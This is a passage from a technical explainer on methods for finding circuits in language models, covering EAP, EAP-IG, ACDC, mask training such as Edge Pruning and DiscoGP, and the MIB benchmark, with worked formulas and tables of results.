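with k running from 1 to m. In the example with 3 and 0, five steps put x at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The gradient is 1 at the first point and 0 at the other four, so the average is 0.2 and the score is −0.6. A hundred steps give −0.99, close to the true −1. Hanna and colleagues found five steps enough in practice, which makes EAP-IG about five times as expensive as EAP and still far cheaper than ACDC. It also works with KL divergence, since the gradient is not zero at the blended prompts.

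Because EAP-IG blends whole prompts, it can give credit to redundant edges that score 0 when each is corrupted alone. Let f(x, y) = min(x + y, 1), with both inputs at 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. This function is an OR gate, since either input alone is enough to produce an output of 1. Corrupting only one input doesn't change the output, so even an exact measurement on the intact model scores both edges 0. ACDC drops whichever edge it tests first and then keeps the other, as Conmy and colleagues confirmed on a tiny transformer built to contain an OR gate. EAP-IG moves both inputs together. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the way from 0 to 1 and 0 on the second half, so with many steps each edge scores about −0.5, and the two scores add up to the full change of −1.

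Hanna and colleagues compared EAP, EAP-IG and measured single-edge effects on six tasks in GPT-2 small, looking for circuits with 1 to 2 per cent of the edges and a faithfulness of at least 85 per cent. EAP fell furthest behind on subject-verb agreement ("The keys on the cabinet" should continue with "are"), where its circuits were completely unfaithful below 1,000 edges. This was partly because EAP underrated an essential edge, from the embeddings to the first MLP, that EAP-IG ranked high. On naming the country of a capital city, EAP-IG's circuits were more faithful than EAP's by at least 0.2 at every size. The exception was IOI, where, with the logit difference, circuits from both estimates levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while those from measured effects soon passed 0.8.

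More accurate estimates explain only part of EAP-IG's advantage. Its scores correlate more strongly than EAP's with the measured effects (above 0.8 on every task), and it agrees better with the measurements about which 50 or so edges matter most. But its total error is not consistently smaller than EAP's, and EAP's ranking of all edges is closer to the measured ranking. Measured effects are also an imperfect standard. On a task where "diamonds, and other" should lead to "gems", selecting edges by EAP-IG with KL divergence produced a fully faithful circuit of 2,000 edges, while selecting them by measured effect did not. The OR gate suggests one way this can happen, since measuring edges one at a time misses any pair that can substitute for each other. Hanna and colleagues offer an explanation less favorable to EAP-IG, that the circuit may perform so well because it lacks heads that lower the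 full model's performance.

### Assembling a circuit from scores

Taking the n highest-scoring edges may not give a working circuit. If a head has an outgoing edge in the circuit but no incoming one, all its inputs are corrupted, and the outgoing edge carries only what it would on the corrupted prompt. Hanna and colleagues therefore build the circuit backwards from the output, repeatedly adding the highest-scoring edge that leads into a node already in the circuit. Afterwards they delete every node that has lost its connection on either side.

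This greedy procedure can choose edges that are later deleted. Suppose the edges from nodes A and B to the output score 5 and 4, and the edges from the input to A and B score 1 and 4. With a budget of two edges, the greedy search picks the edges from A and B to the output. Neither node is then connected to the input, so the clean-up deletes both. The best choice was the path through B, which has a total score of 8. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits of 100 and 200 edges lost all their edges in this way.

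Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, replaced the greedy search with integer linear programming, which finds the best set of yes-or-no choices under given constraints. With a(e) for the score of edge e, and x(e) equal to 1 if the circuit keeps it and 0 if not, the program maximises

Σ a(e) · x(e), subject to Σ x(e) ≤ k

where k is the budget. Further constraints require every node in use to have at least one incoming edge (except the input) and one outgoing edge (except the output). An optional constraint reserves a minimum share of the budget for edges with positive scores, which help the model on the task. Without it, ranking by absolute value can fill a small circuit with edges that work against the right answer.

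The same team also checked whether the scores are reliable. They used bootstrapping, drawing ten new samples from the training prompts with replacement and running EAP-IG on each. On IOI in GPT-2 small, 9.1 per cent of edges with a non-negligible average score scored positive in some samples and negative in others. Nikankin and colleagues compute a 95 per cent confidence interval for each edge and keep the edge only if the interval lies clearly on one side of zero.

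### What the benchmark found

Researchers had mostly tested their methods on tasks and metrics they chose themselves. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a common test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. It covers IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions from the ARC collection, all with zero-shot prompts. The four models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, and the benchmark leaves out models that do badly on a task.

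Each method has to supply circuits of several sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the edges upwards. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit with a share k of the edges, the two measures are

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, rewards circuits that do the task as well as possible, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit–model distance, rewards circuits that behave like the full model, and 0 is best. Circuits with a faithfulness of 1.5 at every size would have a CPR of 1.5, better than the full model's 1, and a CMD of 0.5, which is poor. The benchmark ranks edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD, so the two measures usually describe different circuits from the same method.

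Mueller and colleagues found that attribution methods (EAP and its relatives) and methods that train a mask did best. The 2025 BlackboxNLP workshop then held a shared task to seek improvements, and three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. Mondorf and colleagues entered a method that averages the scores of three versions of EAP with those of a mask trained by gradient descent. The table gives some of the results from *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) for test prompts that the entrants could not see. The second version of EAP-IG blends node outputs instead of the embeddings.

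| Method | CMD, IOI, GPT-2 | CMD, IOI, Qwen 2.5 | CMD, hard ARC, Llama 3.1 | CPR, IOI, GPT-2 | CPR, IOI, Qwen 2.5 | CPR, hard ARC, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | – | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.82 |
| EAP-IG, embeddings | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 1.85 | 1.63 | 0.98 |
| EAP-IG, node outputs | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 1.82 | 1.63 | 0.63 |
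| Averaged scores | 0.03 | 0.02 | – | 2.43 | 1.88 | – |
| Integer programming entry | 0.02 | 0.01 | – | 1.89 | 1.71 | – |

EAP-IG on embeddings has a better CPR than plain EAP on all eleven combinations of model and task. The CMD results are mixed, and plain EAP has the lowest distance of the three methods on the hard science questions. Averaging scores gave the best CPR on IOI in GPT-2, at 2.43. This means that the circuits prefer the right name on average 2.43 times as strongly as the full model does, so they are good at the task but do not describe the model well.

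The gains from better assembly were modest. On the public test prompts, Nikankin and colleagues' best combination for each measure beat the greedy search in four of six cases. On IOI in GPT-2, the best combination lowered the CMD from 0.0308 to 0.0294. The integer program reached much higher total scores than the greedy search, yet faithfulness hardly improved, which suggests that the scores themselves are the main limitation. Filtering out edges with unstable signs helped CPR but could harm CMD. On IOI in Qwen 2.5, filtering raised the CMD on the validation prompts from 0.025 to 0.285, so some of the discarded edges evidently mattered.

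A low CMD is also weak evidence that a method finds good small circuits. Both integrals weight all circuit sizes equally, so circuits with up to 1 per cent of the edges make up only about a hundredth of the range. A method whose circuits recover nothing with up to 1 per cent of the edges and everything from 2 per cent on would have a CMD of about 0.015, as good as the best entries in the table. Yet researchers most want to study circuits of about that size. A method whose circuits recover nothing until they include more than half the edges has a CMD of about 0.75, about the same as choosing edges at random.

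The correct circuit is known for only one model in *MIB*, a small one that the benchmark's creators trained to contain a particular IOI circuit. EAP-IG on node outputs was best at identifying that circuit's edges, scoring 0.81 (1 is perfect). EAP-IG on embeddings scored 0.71, slightly below plain EAP's 0.73. One artificial model isn't enough to determine which method is better, but the result illustrates that the most faithful circuit need not be the most accurate one.

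*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD makes a method look worse for correctly finding strong negative edges, because including them in small circuits lowers the circuits' faithfulness. This is a fair objection to using CMD to judge how well a method finds edges, but CMD measures behaviour, and a small circuit dominated by negative edges does behave differently from the model. Newer scoring methods are still compared on CMD. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), RelP, a method that changes how gradients pass through the model's nonlinear parts, had the lowest CMD on three of five Llama 3.1 tasks and the second lowest on the other two.

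### How stable are the scores?

If a circuit describes the model, a new sample of similar prompts should produce nearly the same circuit. To test this, Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000, ran the search on each set, and measured the overlap (IoU) between the resulting circuits. They attribute part of EAP-IG's instability to its formula, which multiplies the average gradient by the total change in an edge's value, as if the value changed at a constant rate.

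Suppose an edge feeds the function min(x, 1), and its value rises from 0 to 1 over the first half of the path between the prompts and from 1 to 4 over the second. The true effect is 1. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so EAP-IG multiplies the total change of 4 by the average gradient of 0.5 and gets 2 (ignoring the sign). A second edge, whose value changes steadily and whose true effect is 1.5, gets the correct score of 1.5 but ranks below the first even though its effect is larger. Wu and colleagues' alternative, CEAP, multiplies the gradient in each segment by the change in that segment, which gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 3 = 1. They prove that CEAP always ranks edges correctly when their effects are additive, and that EAP-IG does not. In a real transformer effects also interact, so the proof covers only part of the problem. In their experiments on four models, CEAP's circuits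 overlapped from sample to sample at least about as much as EAP-IG's and were similarly faithful.

The wording of the prompts makes a larger difference. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 agreement prompts in GPT-2 small, and the sentence templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. A score averaged over both groups may therefore describe neither well.

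Scores can be very stable when the wording is fixed. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, used EAP-IG to study whether models expect a living or a lifeless noun after phrases like "The victim was examined by the". They repeated the search with three samples in each of four models and found overlaps of 0.8 to 1.0. Chance cannot account for this, because their largest circuits have about 13 per cent of the edges, and two random sets of that size would have an overlap of only 0.07. However, all the prompts shared one template, and the searches used only prompts on which the model showed a clear preference, so the conditions favoured high overlap.

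ACDC is also unstable, because the outcome of each test depends on which edges have already been removed. Conmy and colleagues normally tested the heads in a layer from the highest number to the lowest. On a task that requires repeating an earlier sequence, in a model with two layers of eight heads, they got better results by reversing this order. Swapping two heads within a layer changes their numbers but not the model's computation, so a result that depends on the numbering is partly a product of the search. However, low overlap between runs doesn't necessarily mean the search is faulty, because a model may contain several subnetworks that do the same task.

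### Learning how to search

All these methods start from scratch for each task. Khadka instead used reinforcement learning to train a single search policy on twelve tasks in GPT-2 small: four variants each of IOI, the year task and Python documentation. The policy starts with the 3,000 edges that EAP-IG scores highest. At each step it can remove 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, remove all remaining edges out of one node, or stop. Its reward rises as the circuit shrinks, but falls steeply if faithfulness drops below a target. Faithfulness here is based on KL divergence.

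Khadka then applied the policy to seven new tasks. Without further training, it found circuits with a faithfulness between 0.83 and 0.87 on four of them, and 0.997 on predicting a gendered pronoun. Briefly training it further on each new task improved most of these circuits. The table compares the smallest circuits that reached a faithfulness of 0.9. For the last three tasks, the policy's results are from after the extra training.

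| Task | ACDC | EAP-IG | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 211 edges | 1,000 | 1,123 |
| Later year | 84 | 100 | 464 |
| Gendered pronoun | 67 | 100 | 390 |
| Simple syllogism | 108 | none up to 3,000 | 290 |
| Capital of a country | none (best 0.72) | 3,000 | 650 (at 0.89) |

ACDC found the smallest circuit on nine of the ten tasks in the full comparison, evidently because it tests each edge with the earlier removals still in place. It failed on capitals, where no threshold that Khadka tried worked. EAP-IG does well when a few edges account for most of the effect, but needs thousands when the effect is spread across many edges. On most tasks, the policy's circuits are more faithful than the same number of top-scoring EAP-IG edges, so the policy has learned something beyond the ranking it starts from.

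The policy does not yet save computation. Applying it takes about 2,500 runs of the model per task, compared with an average of about 8,300 for ACDC, but training it took around 600,000. It would have to be applied to about a hundred new tasks to make up for that training, and its circuits would still be larger than ACDC's. The extra training adds another 40,000 runs per task, about twice as many as the ACDC search that used the most runs.

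## How are edges and weights chosen by training a mask?

An edge's effect depends on which other edges are present, but scoring methods evaluate edges largely one at a time. Mask training searches for the whole subnetwork at once. Researchers give every edge or weight a switch, keep the model's trained weights fixed, and adjust only the switches by gradient descent. The loss is lower when the masked model does the task well and higher when more switches are on.

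Gradient descent relies on small changes having small effects, but a switch jumps from 0 to 1. Researchers therefore pair each switch with a number that can change smoothly. At every training step, this number and some random noise together determine the switch's setting.

The gradients in this search are closely related to EAP scores. As before, the later node reads m · y + (1 − m) · s from an edge with switch m, real value y and substitute s. The gradient of the loss with respect to m is

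(y − s) · ∇L

which is the EAP formula with the opposite sign. EAP evaluates it once, in the intact model. Mask training evaluates it thousands of times, each time with a different set of edges switched off. An edge that makes no difference while its backup is present can therefore still gain a place in the mask, because in some steps the backup is off.

### Masks over weights

Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, trained masks over the weights of BERT, Google's 2018 language model, to find a better way to test what a model has learned about language. The usual test, called probing, trains a small extra network to predict a property such as part of speech from the model's internal vectors, but that network may learn the task itself. Cao and colleagues instead looked for a part of BERT that does the task with only a classification layer on top. They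 trained that layer on labelled examples, so this was not a zero-shot test.

Their method multiplies each weight by a switch Z, which follows what is known as a hard-concrete distribution. If U is a random number between 0 and 1,

S = σ( (ln(U / (1 − U)) + θ) / β )

Z = min(1, max(0, 1.2 · S − 0.1))

The sigmoid σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts θ, and a higher θ makes larger values of Z more likely. The constant β, called the temperature, controls how close S tends to be to 0 or 1. The second line stretches S a little and cuts off the ends, so that Z is exactly 0 when S is below 1/12 and exactly 1 when S is above 11/12. In between, Z is a fraction and the weight is partly on.

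The loss is the error on the task plus λ times the average probability that a switch is not zero. This probability is σ(θ + β ln 11), which is differentiable in θ, unlike a count of non-zero switches. Cao and colleagues keep λ at zero for the first quarter of training, raise it steadily over the next half, and then hold it constant.

Dependency parsing is the task of identifying which word in a sentence each word depends on. BERT's subnetworks scored 87 per cent on it, compared with 77 per cent for ordinary probing, which trains an extra network. The same search scored 54 per cent when the layers above BERT's embeddings had random weights, so a trained mask and classification layer can learn part of the task without pretrained weights in those layers.

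A switch can control a single weight, a neuron or a whole matrix. Cao and colleagues masked 72 matrices in BERT, each with 768 rows and 768 columns. This requires 42.5 million switches with one per weight, 55,296 with one per neuron, or 72 with one per matrix. Even with 72 switches, the subnetworks were highly accurate at parsing and at labelling parts of speech.

*Out of Spuriousity* (2024) describes a variant by Csordás and colleagues in which every weight starts with a 90 per cent probability of being kept, and the final mask keeps the weights whose probability is above 50 per cent. De Cao and colleagues (2022) and Bayazit and colleagues (2023) also trained masks on language models, and Yu and colleagues credit both groups with the complement test.

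A mask over weights does little to simplify the computation graph, because a node drops out only when all its weights are off. Yu and colleagues (2024) report that a weight mask for IOI kept 1.87 per cent of GPT-2 small's weights, but these were spread over 93.6 per cent of the nodes. Such a mask identifies the weights the task needs but gives almost no information about which components need to communicate. When all the weights in a head shared a single switch, the search still kept 71 per cent of the weights and 84 per cent of the nodes on IOI.

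### Masks over edges

Conmy and colleagues adapted Cao and colleagues' method to compare it with ACDC. They removed the classification layer and put switches on the outputs of nodes instead of on individual weights. A switch at 0 replaced a node's output with its value on the corrupted prompt, and a switch between 0 and 1 blended the two. The method could not remove an edge between two nodes that it kept.

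Edge Pruning, a method by Bhaskar and colleagues, gives each edge its own hard-concrete switch. When the switch is at 0.7, the later node receives 70 per cent of the edge's original value and 30 per cent of its corrupted value. The training loss combines the KL divergence between the predictions of the full model and those of the circuit, usually over the whole vocabulary, with a term that controls the circuit's size.

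Cao and colleagues' fixed penalty makes the final size hard to predict. Bhaskar and colleagues instead set a target t for the share of edges to remove. If s is the share removed so far, the second term is

λ₁ · (t − s) + λ₂ · (t − s)²

Gradient descent changes the switches to reduce the loss, while gradient ascent changes λ₁ and λ₂ to increase it. The penalty therefore grows as long as the search misses its target. If λ₁ and λ₂ are both 10, the target is 0.95 and the share removed is 0.90, the penalty is 0.5 + 0.025 = 0.525. If the search overshoots to 0.97, the penalty becomes −0.2 + 0.004 = −0.196. Bhaskar and colleagues want the linear part to encourage overshooting, since otherwise the share removed can stay a constant distance behind the target. They raise the target, t, from 0 over the first 2,500 of 3,000 training steps. Because runs usually settle slightly below the target, they sometimes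 set its final value as high as 1.1, a share that no circuit can reach.

Small circuits were hard to reach with switches on edges alone, so Bhaskar and colleagues added a switch for each node and multiplied the switch of each outgoing edge by it. In GPT-2 small, the node switch of a first-layer head can remove all 409 of the head's outgoing edges in one step (396 to later heads, 12 to MLPs and one to the output).

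Some switches still have fractional values at the end of training, so the program rounds them. It sets a threshold so that the share of switches it keeps equals the average of all the values. For example, if ten switches average 0.3, the three with the highest values become 1 and the others 0. Rounding can change what the circuit does if it relied on partly open edges, so only the rounded circuit's score counts.

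Bhaskar and colleagues compared three methods on IOI in GPT-2 small. Each circuit contained about 3.4 per cent of the model's edges, and every run used one H100 GPU.

| Method | KL divergence, 200 prompts | Time, 200 prompts | KL divergence, 100,000 prompts | Time, 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | – | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

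ACDC took 11 hours on 400 prompts, so it was too slow to run on 100,000. Edge Pruning's running time hardly depends on the number of prompts available, because it always takes 3,000 steps with 32 prompts each. It also found an IOI circuit as faithful as ACDC's with less than half the edges. Its advantage was small, except in the sparsest circuits, when all the IOI prompts came from a single template and on a task of predicting "he" or "she". Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that on such simple tasks an edge's individual effect is already a good guide to its importance.

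The comparison somewhat disadvantages EAP, which cannot use KL divergence to choose its edges, and it leaves out EAP-IG, which can. Edge Pruning's advantage over ACDC is more informative, since ACDC also selects edges by KL divergence. Edge Pruning's main drawback is its memory use, because it has to store every node's output separately. Bhaskar and colleagues still ran it on CodeLlama-13B, using 32 GPUs.

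### DiscoGP's switches

Yu and colleagues' method, DiscoGP (Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning), trains switches on both edges and weights with a single loss. An edge that is off contributes zero, so the result is a sheaf. DiscoGP masks everything except the embedding and unembedding, which in GPT-2 small means 32,491 edges and about 85 million weights.

Each switch has a learnable number l, called its logit by analogy with the scores of tokens. At every step the program draws two random numbers U₁ and U₂ between 0 and 1 and computes the score

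s = σ( (l − ln(ln U₁ / ln U₂)) / τ )

where τ is the temperature. This is a Gumbel-sigmoid, named after the type of noise in it. The switch is on if s is above 0.5.

For a switch with l = −2 and τ = 1, if both draws are 0.5, the ratio of their logarithms is 1 and the noise term is ln 1 = 0. The score is σ(−2) = 0.12, so the switch is off. If the draws are 0.9 and 0.1, the ratio is −0.105 / −2.303 = 0.046 and its logarithm is −3.08. The score is then σ(−2 + 3.08) = 0.75, so the switch is on. The noise therefore means that training still tests edges and weights whose switches are currently likely to be off.

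How often this switch is on can be worked out exactly. The score exceeds 0.5 when l is greater than the noise term, which is the same as

−ln U₁ < eˡ · (−ln U₂)

Both −ln U₁ and −ln U₂ follow the exponential distribution with mean 1. For two independent draws A and B from that distribution, the probability that A < cB is c / (1 + c). Setting c = eˡ gives eˡ / (1 + eˡ), which is σ(l). The switch with l = −2 is therefore on in about 12 per cent of draws, whatever the temperature.

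The program then turns the score into a switch value with what is called a straight-through estimator:

m = [ 1(s > 0.5) − s ] + s

Here 1(s > 0.5) is 1 if the score is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. When the program runs the model, the two copies of s cancel and m is exactly 0 or 1. When it computes gradients, it treats the bracket as a constant, so m gets the same gradient as s. In the second draw above, m is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1 and its gradient with respect to l is 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19. In the first, m is 0 but the gradient is still about 0.10, so training can still turn on a switch that is off.

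So the model never runs with a half-open edge, and DiscoGP avoids the rounding problem of hard-concrete masks. But the gradient is not the true derivative of what the model computes. The true derivative of a step is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it does not exist, so training depends on the substitute gradient changing the mask in a useful direction.

### What DiscoGP rewards

The loss has three parts. The fidelity loss is

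L_fidelity = − Σᵢ ln p_m(ŷᵢ | xᵢ)

where xᵢ is a prompt, ŷᵢ is the full model's most probable answer, and p_m is the probability that the masked model gives to that answer. A prompt on which the subnetwork gives this answer 90 per cent adds 0.11 to the loss, and one on which it gives 10 per cent adds 2.30.

The mask is trained to reproduce the model's own answer, whether or not it is correct. Cao and colleagues trained on correct labels instead, which favours a mask that leaves out whatever causes the model's mistakes. The subnetwork can then perform better than the model it is supposed to describe. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, the choice of target makes little difference on facts or IOI, because GPT-2 small answers nearly all of those prompts correctly.

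DiscoGP's fidelity loss trains the subnetwork to imitate the full model's answer, which is a looser requirement than imitating its probabilities, as Edge Pruning does. The loss keeps falling as the subnetwork becomes more confident in that answer than the full model is. For example, if only two names are counted, the full model might give Mary 97% and John 3%. An exact copy of the model would then have a fidelity loss of 0.030, while a subnetwork that gives Mary 99.9% and John 0.1% would have a lower loss of 0.001, even though its KL divergence from the model is 0.07 and the copy's is 0.

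The completeness loss applies to the complement, whose mask m̃ has a 1 wherever m has a 0 and the reverse:

L_complete = − Σᵢ Σₖ (1/K) · ln p_m̃(yₖ | xᵢ)

The K possible answers are y₁ to y_K, and on IOI they are the two names. The loss is lowest when the complement gives every answer the same probability. With two answers, that minimum is 0.69 per prompt. A complement that gives one name a probability of 99 per cent has a loss of 2.31, whether that name is right or wrong. Training therefore pushes the complement towards random guessing and away from reliably choosing the wrong answer.

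The completeness loss matters when the model contains backups. If either of two edges is enough for the task, the fidelity and sparsity losses can both be low with only one of them included, while the completeness loss favours including both. It also favours including parts that every task needs.

A complement can have a low completeness loss and still have an accuracy far from 50 per cent. If it gives the wrong name a probability of 51 per cent on every prompt, its loss is only 0.0002 above the minimum, but its accuracy is zero. This may partly explain why some complements in the 2024 paper scored far below chance.

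The last part is the sparsity loss:

L_sparse = (1/|m_θ|) · Σ σ(lᵢ) + (1/|m_E|) · Σ σ(lᵢ)

The first sum runs over the switches for weights and the second over the switches for edges, and |m_θ| and |m_E| are the numbers of these switches. Since σ(l) is the probability that a switch is on, each term is the expected share of weights or edges kept in a random draw. The switch with l = −2 counts as 0.12 of a switch even in a step where it is off. This penalty always gives the same gradient for the same l, whereas a penalty on the actual zeros and ones would vary with the noise.

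DiscoGP minimises the weighted sum

L = L_fidelity + λ_c · L_complete + λ_s · L_sparse

where the researchers choose λ_c and λ_s. What λ_s does is easiest to see with a single edge. Hold all other switches fixed, let p be the probability that the edge is on, and let L_on and L_off be the rest of the loss (fidelity and weighted completeness) with the edge on and off. The expected total, leaving out the constant cost of the other switches, is

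p · L_on + (1 − p) · L_off + λ_s · p / |m_E|

This is a straight line in p, so its lowest point is at p = 1 or p = 0. The edge is worth keeping if removing it raises the rest of the loss by more than λ_s / |m_E|. If λ_s were 100, this threshold would be 100 / 32,491, or about 0.003. The threshold plays the same role as τ in ACDC, except that in DiscoGP the other switches keep changing while the edge is being tested.

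The same calculation gives a much lower threshold for weights. Because the loss averages over each kind of switch separately, keeping one edge adds as much to the loss as keeping about 2,600 weights. The formula therefore partly determines the trade-off between a sheaf with few edges and one with few weights.

### Cleaning up, and the cost of many switches

None of the three losses ensures that the surviving edges lead to the output. In the one-block model, training might keep the edge from h₁ to the MLP but drop the one from the MLP to the output. The first edge then feeds a node whose output is unused. To remove such edges after training, Yu and colleagues delete every node whose weights are all off, then trace the graph backwards from the output and delete the edges that the trace does not reach.

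The 2024 version also deletes nodes that the input cannot reach, on the grounds that they no longer affect the prediction. This is not guaranteed in GPT-2, because its parts have biases, constants added to their results. A node that reads only zeros can still pass a constant to later nodes, so deleting it could change the prediction, a risk that the backward trace does not carry.

The large number of weight switches can also lead to overfitting. A single PARAREL relation has fewer than 1,000 prompts, so DiscoGP sets more than 80,000 switches per training prompt. A mask with that many switches can fit the particular prompts, so a good score on them is weak evidence that the subnetwork does the task in general. An edge mask has about 30 switches per prompt, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

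Edge switches are comparatively few, but they need a lot of memory. In *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models*, Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026) applied DiscoGP to the speech models HuBERT and Wav2Vec 2.0. During the edge search, neither HuBERT nor a Llama model with about a billion weights fit on a 24-gigabyte GPU. Trained masks had switched off most of the edges from early layers into later queries and keys, so they let each head read only from the current and previous blocks. By their formula, this reduces the edge switches in GPT-2 small from 32,491 to about 12,400.

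The shortcut mostly preserved accuracy on speech. On consonant identification, accuracy fell from 79 to 71 per cent in HuBERT but rose from 81 to 84 in Wav2Vec 2.0. Restricting the MLPs' inputs as well reduced accuracy to 8 per cent in HuBERT and 36 in Wav2Vec 2.0. Wei and colleagues write that their variant leaves the discovered circuits unchanged, but a search that rules out long-range edges into the heads cannot find any circuit that uses them.

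### Why nobody finds the smallest subnetwork

Mask training avoids an impossible search through all subsets, but it doesn't guarantee that the result is the smallest. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, examined whether a better algorithm could provide that guarantee. They studied MLPs and measured a circuit's size in neurons. One of their problems is to find a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on a single input, where the network, the input and u are given.

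They proved that many versions of this problem are NP-hard. No algorithm can solve every case of an NP-hard problem in a time that grows only as a power of the problem's size unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The problem remains hard even when the network has only a few layers. The hard versions are also hard to approximate in the standard senses, including finding a circuit guaranteed to be within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest.

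These results concern the worst case, and they cover MLPs rather than whole transformers. IOI in GPT-2 small could still be an easy case, but there is no known way to tell, so in practice a "minimal" subnetwork is the smallest one found so far.

The word can also refer to weaker properties that are easier to establish. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four, using a toy network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that are each 0 or 1. The network combines the outputs of six parts by exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The parts compute

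v₁ = x₂, v₂ = x₁, v₃ = x₁, v₄ = x₁ XOR x₂, v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂, v₆ = 0

Equal terms cancel in pairs, so the whole network outputs x₂.

| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular part breaks the circuit | v₁ to v₅ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any set of parts breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
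| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer parts | v₁ |

The second example shows why testing parts one at a time is not enough. Removing either v₂ or v₃ alone leaves an unmatched x₁ and gives the wrong output, but removing both leaves v₁, which is correct. Nothing can be removed from the third example, yet it is twice the size of the smallest circuit, which shares no parts with it.

Hadad and colleagues show that a search can find a quasi-minimal circuit with a number of tests that grows only as the logarithm of the network's size, or around 15 tests for the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small. Quasi-minimality is a weak property, since all but one of the circuit's parts could be unnecessary. To reach a locally minimal circuit, a greedy search has to go through the remaining parts repeatedly until no single removal succeeds, whereas ACDC makes only one pass. The number of tests in this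 repeated search can grow as the square of the number of parts, which is about a billion for GPT-2 small's edges.

Wang and colleagues' minimality test, which removes a part in addition to some other set of parts, does not identify the smallest circuit. In *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, Niels and Iván construct circuits that pass all three of Wang and colleagues' criteria but contain smaller circuits that also pass them.

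Mask training alone guarantees none of the four properties. Checking local minimality after training would be practical, because Yu and colleagues' IOI sheaf has only about 660 edges to remove one at a time. That check would not show whether a much smaller sheaf exists elsewhere in the model, and Chen and colleagues later found one with three edges for the same task.

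## How well do these subnetworks do the task alone?

Yu and colleagues compared DiscoGP with four other search methods on GPT-2 small, the only model that every method's original code supports. They ran each method five times per task and averaged the results. After each search, they set everything outside the subnetwork to zero and measured the subnetwork's accuracy on its own.

### The main experiment

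The experiment covers six agreement patterns from BLiMP, twelve relations from PARAREL, and the IOI task, with a separate search for each. The two patterns with reflexives test gender and number. In the four with "this" or "those", the noun may be regular ("this sketch") or irregular ("those cacti"), and an adjective may come before it ("this lost foot").

ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning remove only edges. Weight pruning trains a mask over the weights and keeps every edge. The table gives standalone accuracy in per cent, and the last two columns give the density of DiscoGP's sheaves.

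| Task | ACDC | EAP | Edge Pruning | Weight pruning | DiscoGP | Weights kept | Edges kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive, gender | 83.3 | 89.3 | 88.4 | 97.1 | 98.5 | 1.58% | 3.88% |
| Reflexive, number | 81.0 | 95.3 | 87.9 | 97.7 | 99.7 | 1.36% | 1.94% |
| Noun, regular | 85.3 | 85.7 | 83.7 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 0.19% | 1.92% |
| Noun, irregular | 62.7 | 60.0 | 67.1 | 94.3 | 95.8 | 0.24% | 1.68% |
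| Noun after adjective | 82.4 | 83.5 | 50.3 | 94.7 | 95.5 | 0.52% | 5.71% |
| Irregular noun after adjective | 50.2 | 60.7 | 56.3 | 94.6 | 95.1 | 0.50% | 6.22% |
| IOI | 51.6 | 58.3 | 100 | 98.4 | 100 | 1.79% | 2.03% |
| PARAREL, training prompts | 1.0 | 0.9 | 90.4 | 91.8 | 93.1 | 2.77% | 2.91% |

DiscoGP's sheaves are the most accurate on every task except regular nouns and IOI, where they tie for first. The IOI sheaf keeps about 660 edges and 1.5 million of the 85 million weights that DiscoGP can remove. The sheaf for regular nouns keeps about 160,000 weights.

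These percentages leave out the embedding and unembedding, which hold more than a quarter of GPT-2 small's weights and which the search never prunes. This could matter for grammar, because the vectors for the token "sketches" may already contain some of the information that it is plural.

DiscoGP beats weight pruning by at most two percentage points on any task, and Yu and colleagues don't report how much the five runs varied. The main benefit of also pruning edges is therefore a much simpler graph at about the same accuracy. EAP comes close to DiscoGP on reflexive number agreement, with a KL divergence over the two answers of 0.049 compared with 0.043, but EAP's circuit has more than four times as many edges.

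ACDC scores 51.6 per cent on IOI and 1.0 per cent on PARAREL, both close to guessing. PARAREL is the stricter test. When Yu and colleagues remove the sheaf for continents, the rest of the model names the right continent only 0.35 per cent of the time. Picking one of the seven continents at random would give about 14 per cent, so the right answer evidently has to rank above many other tokens too.

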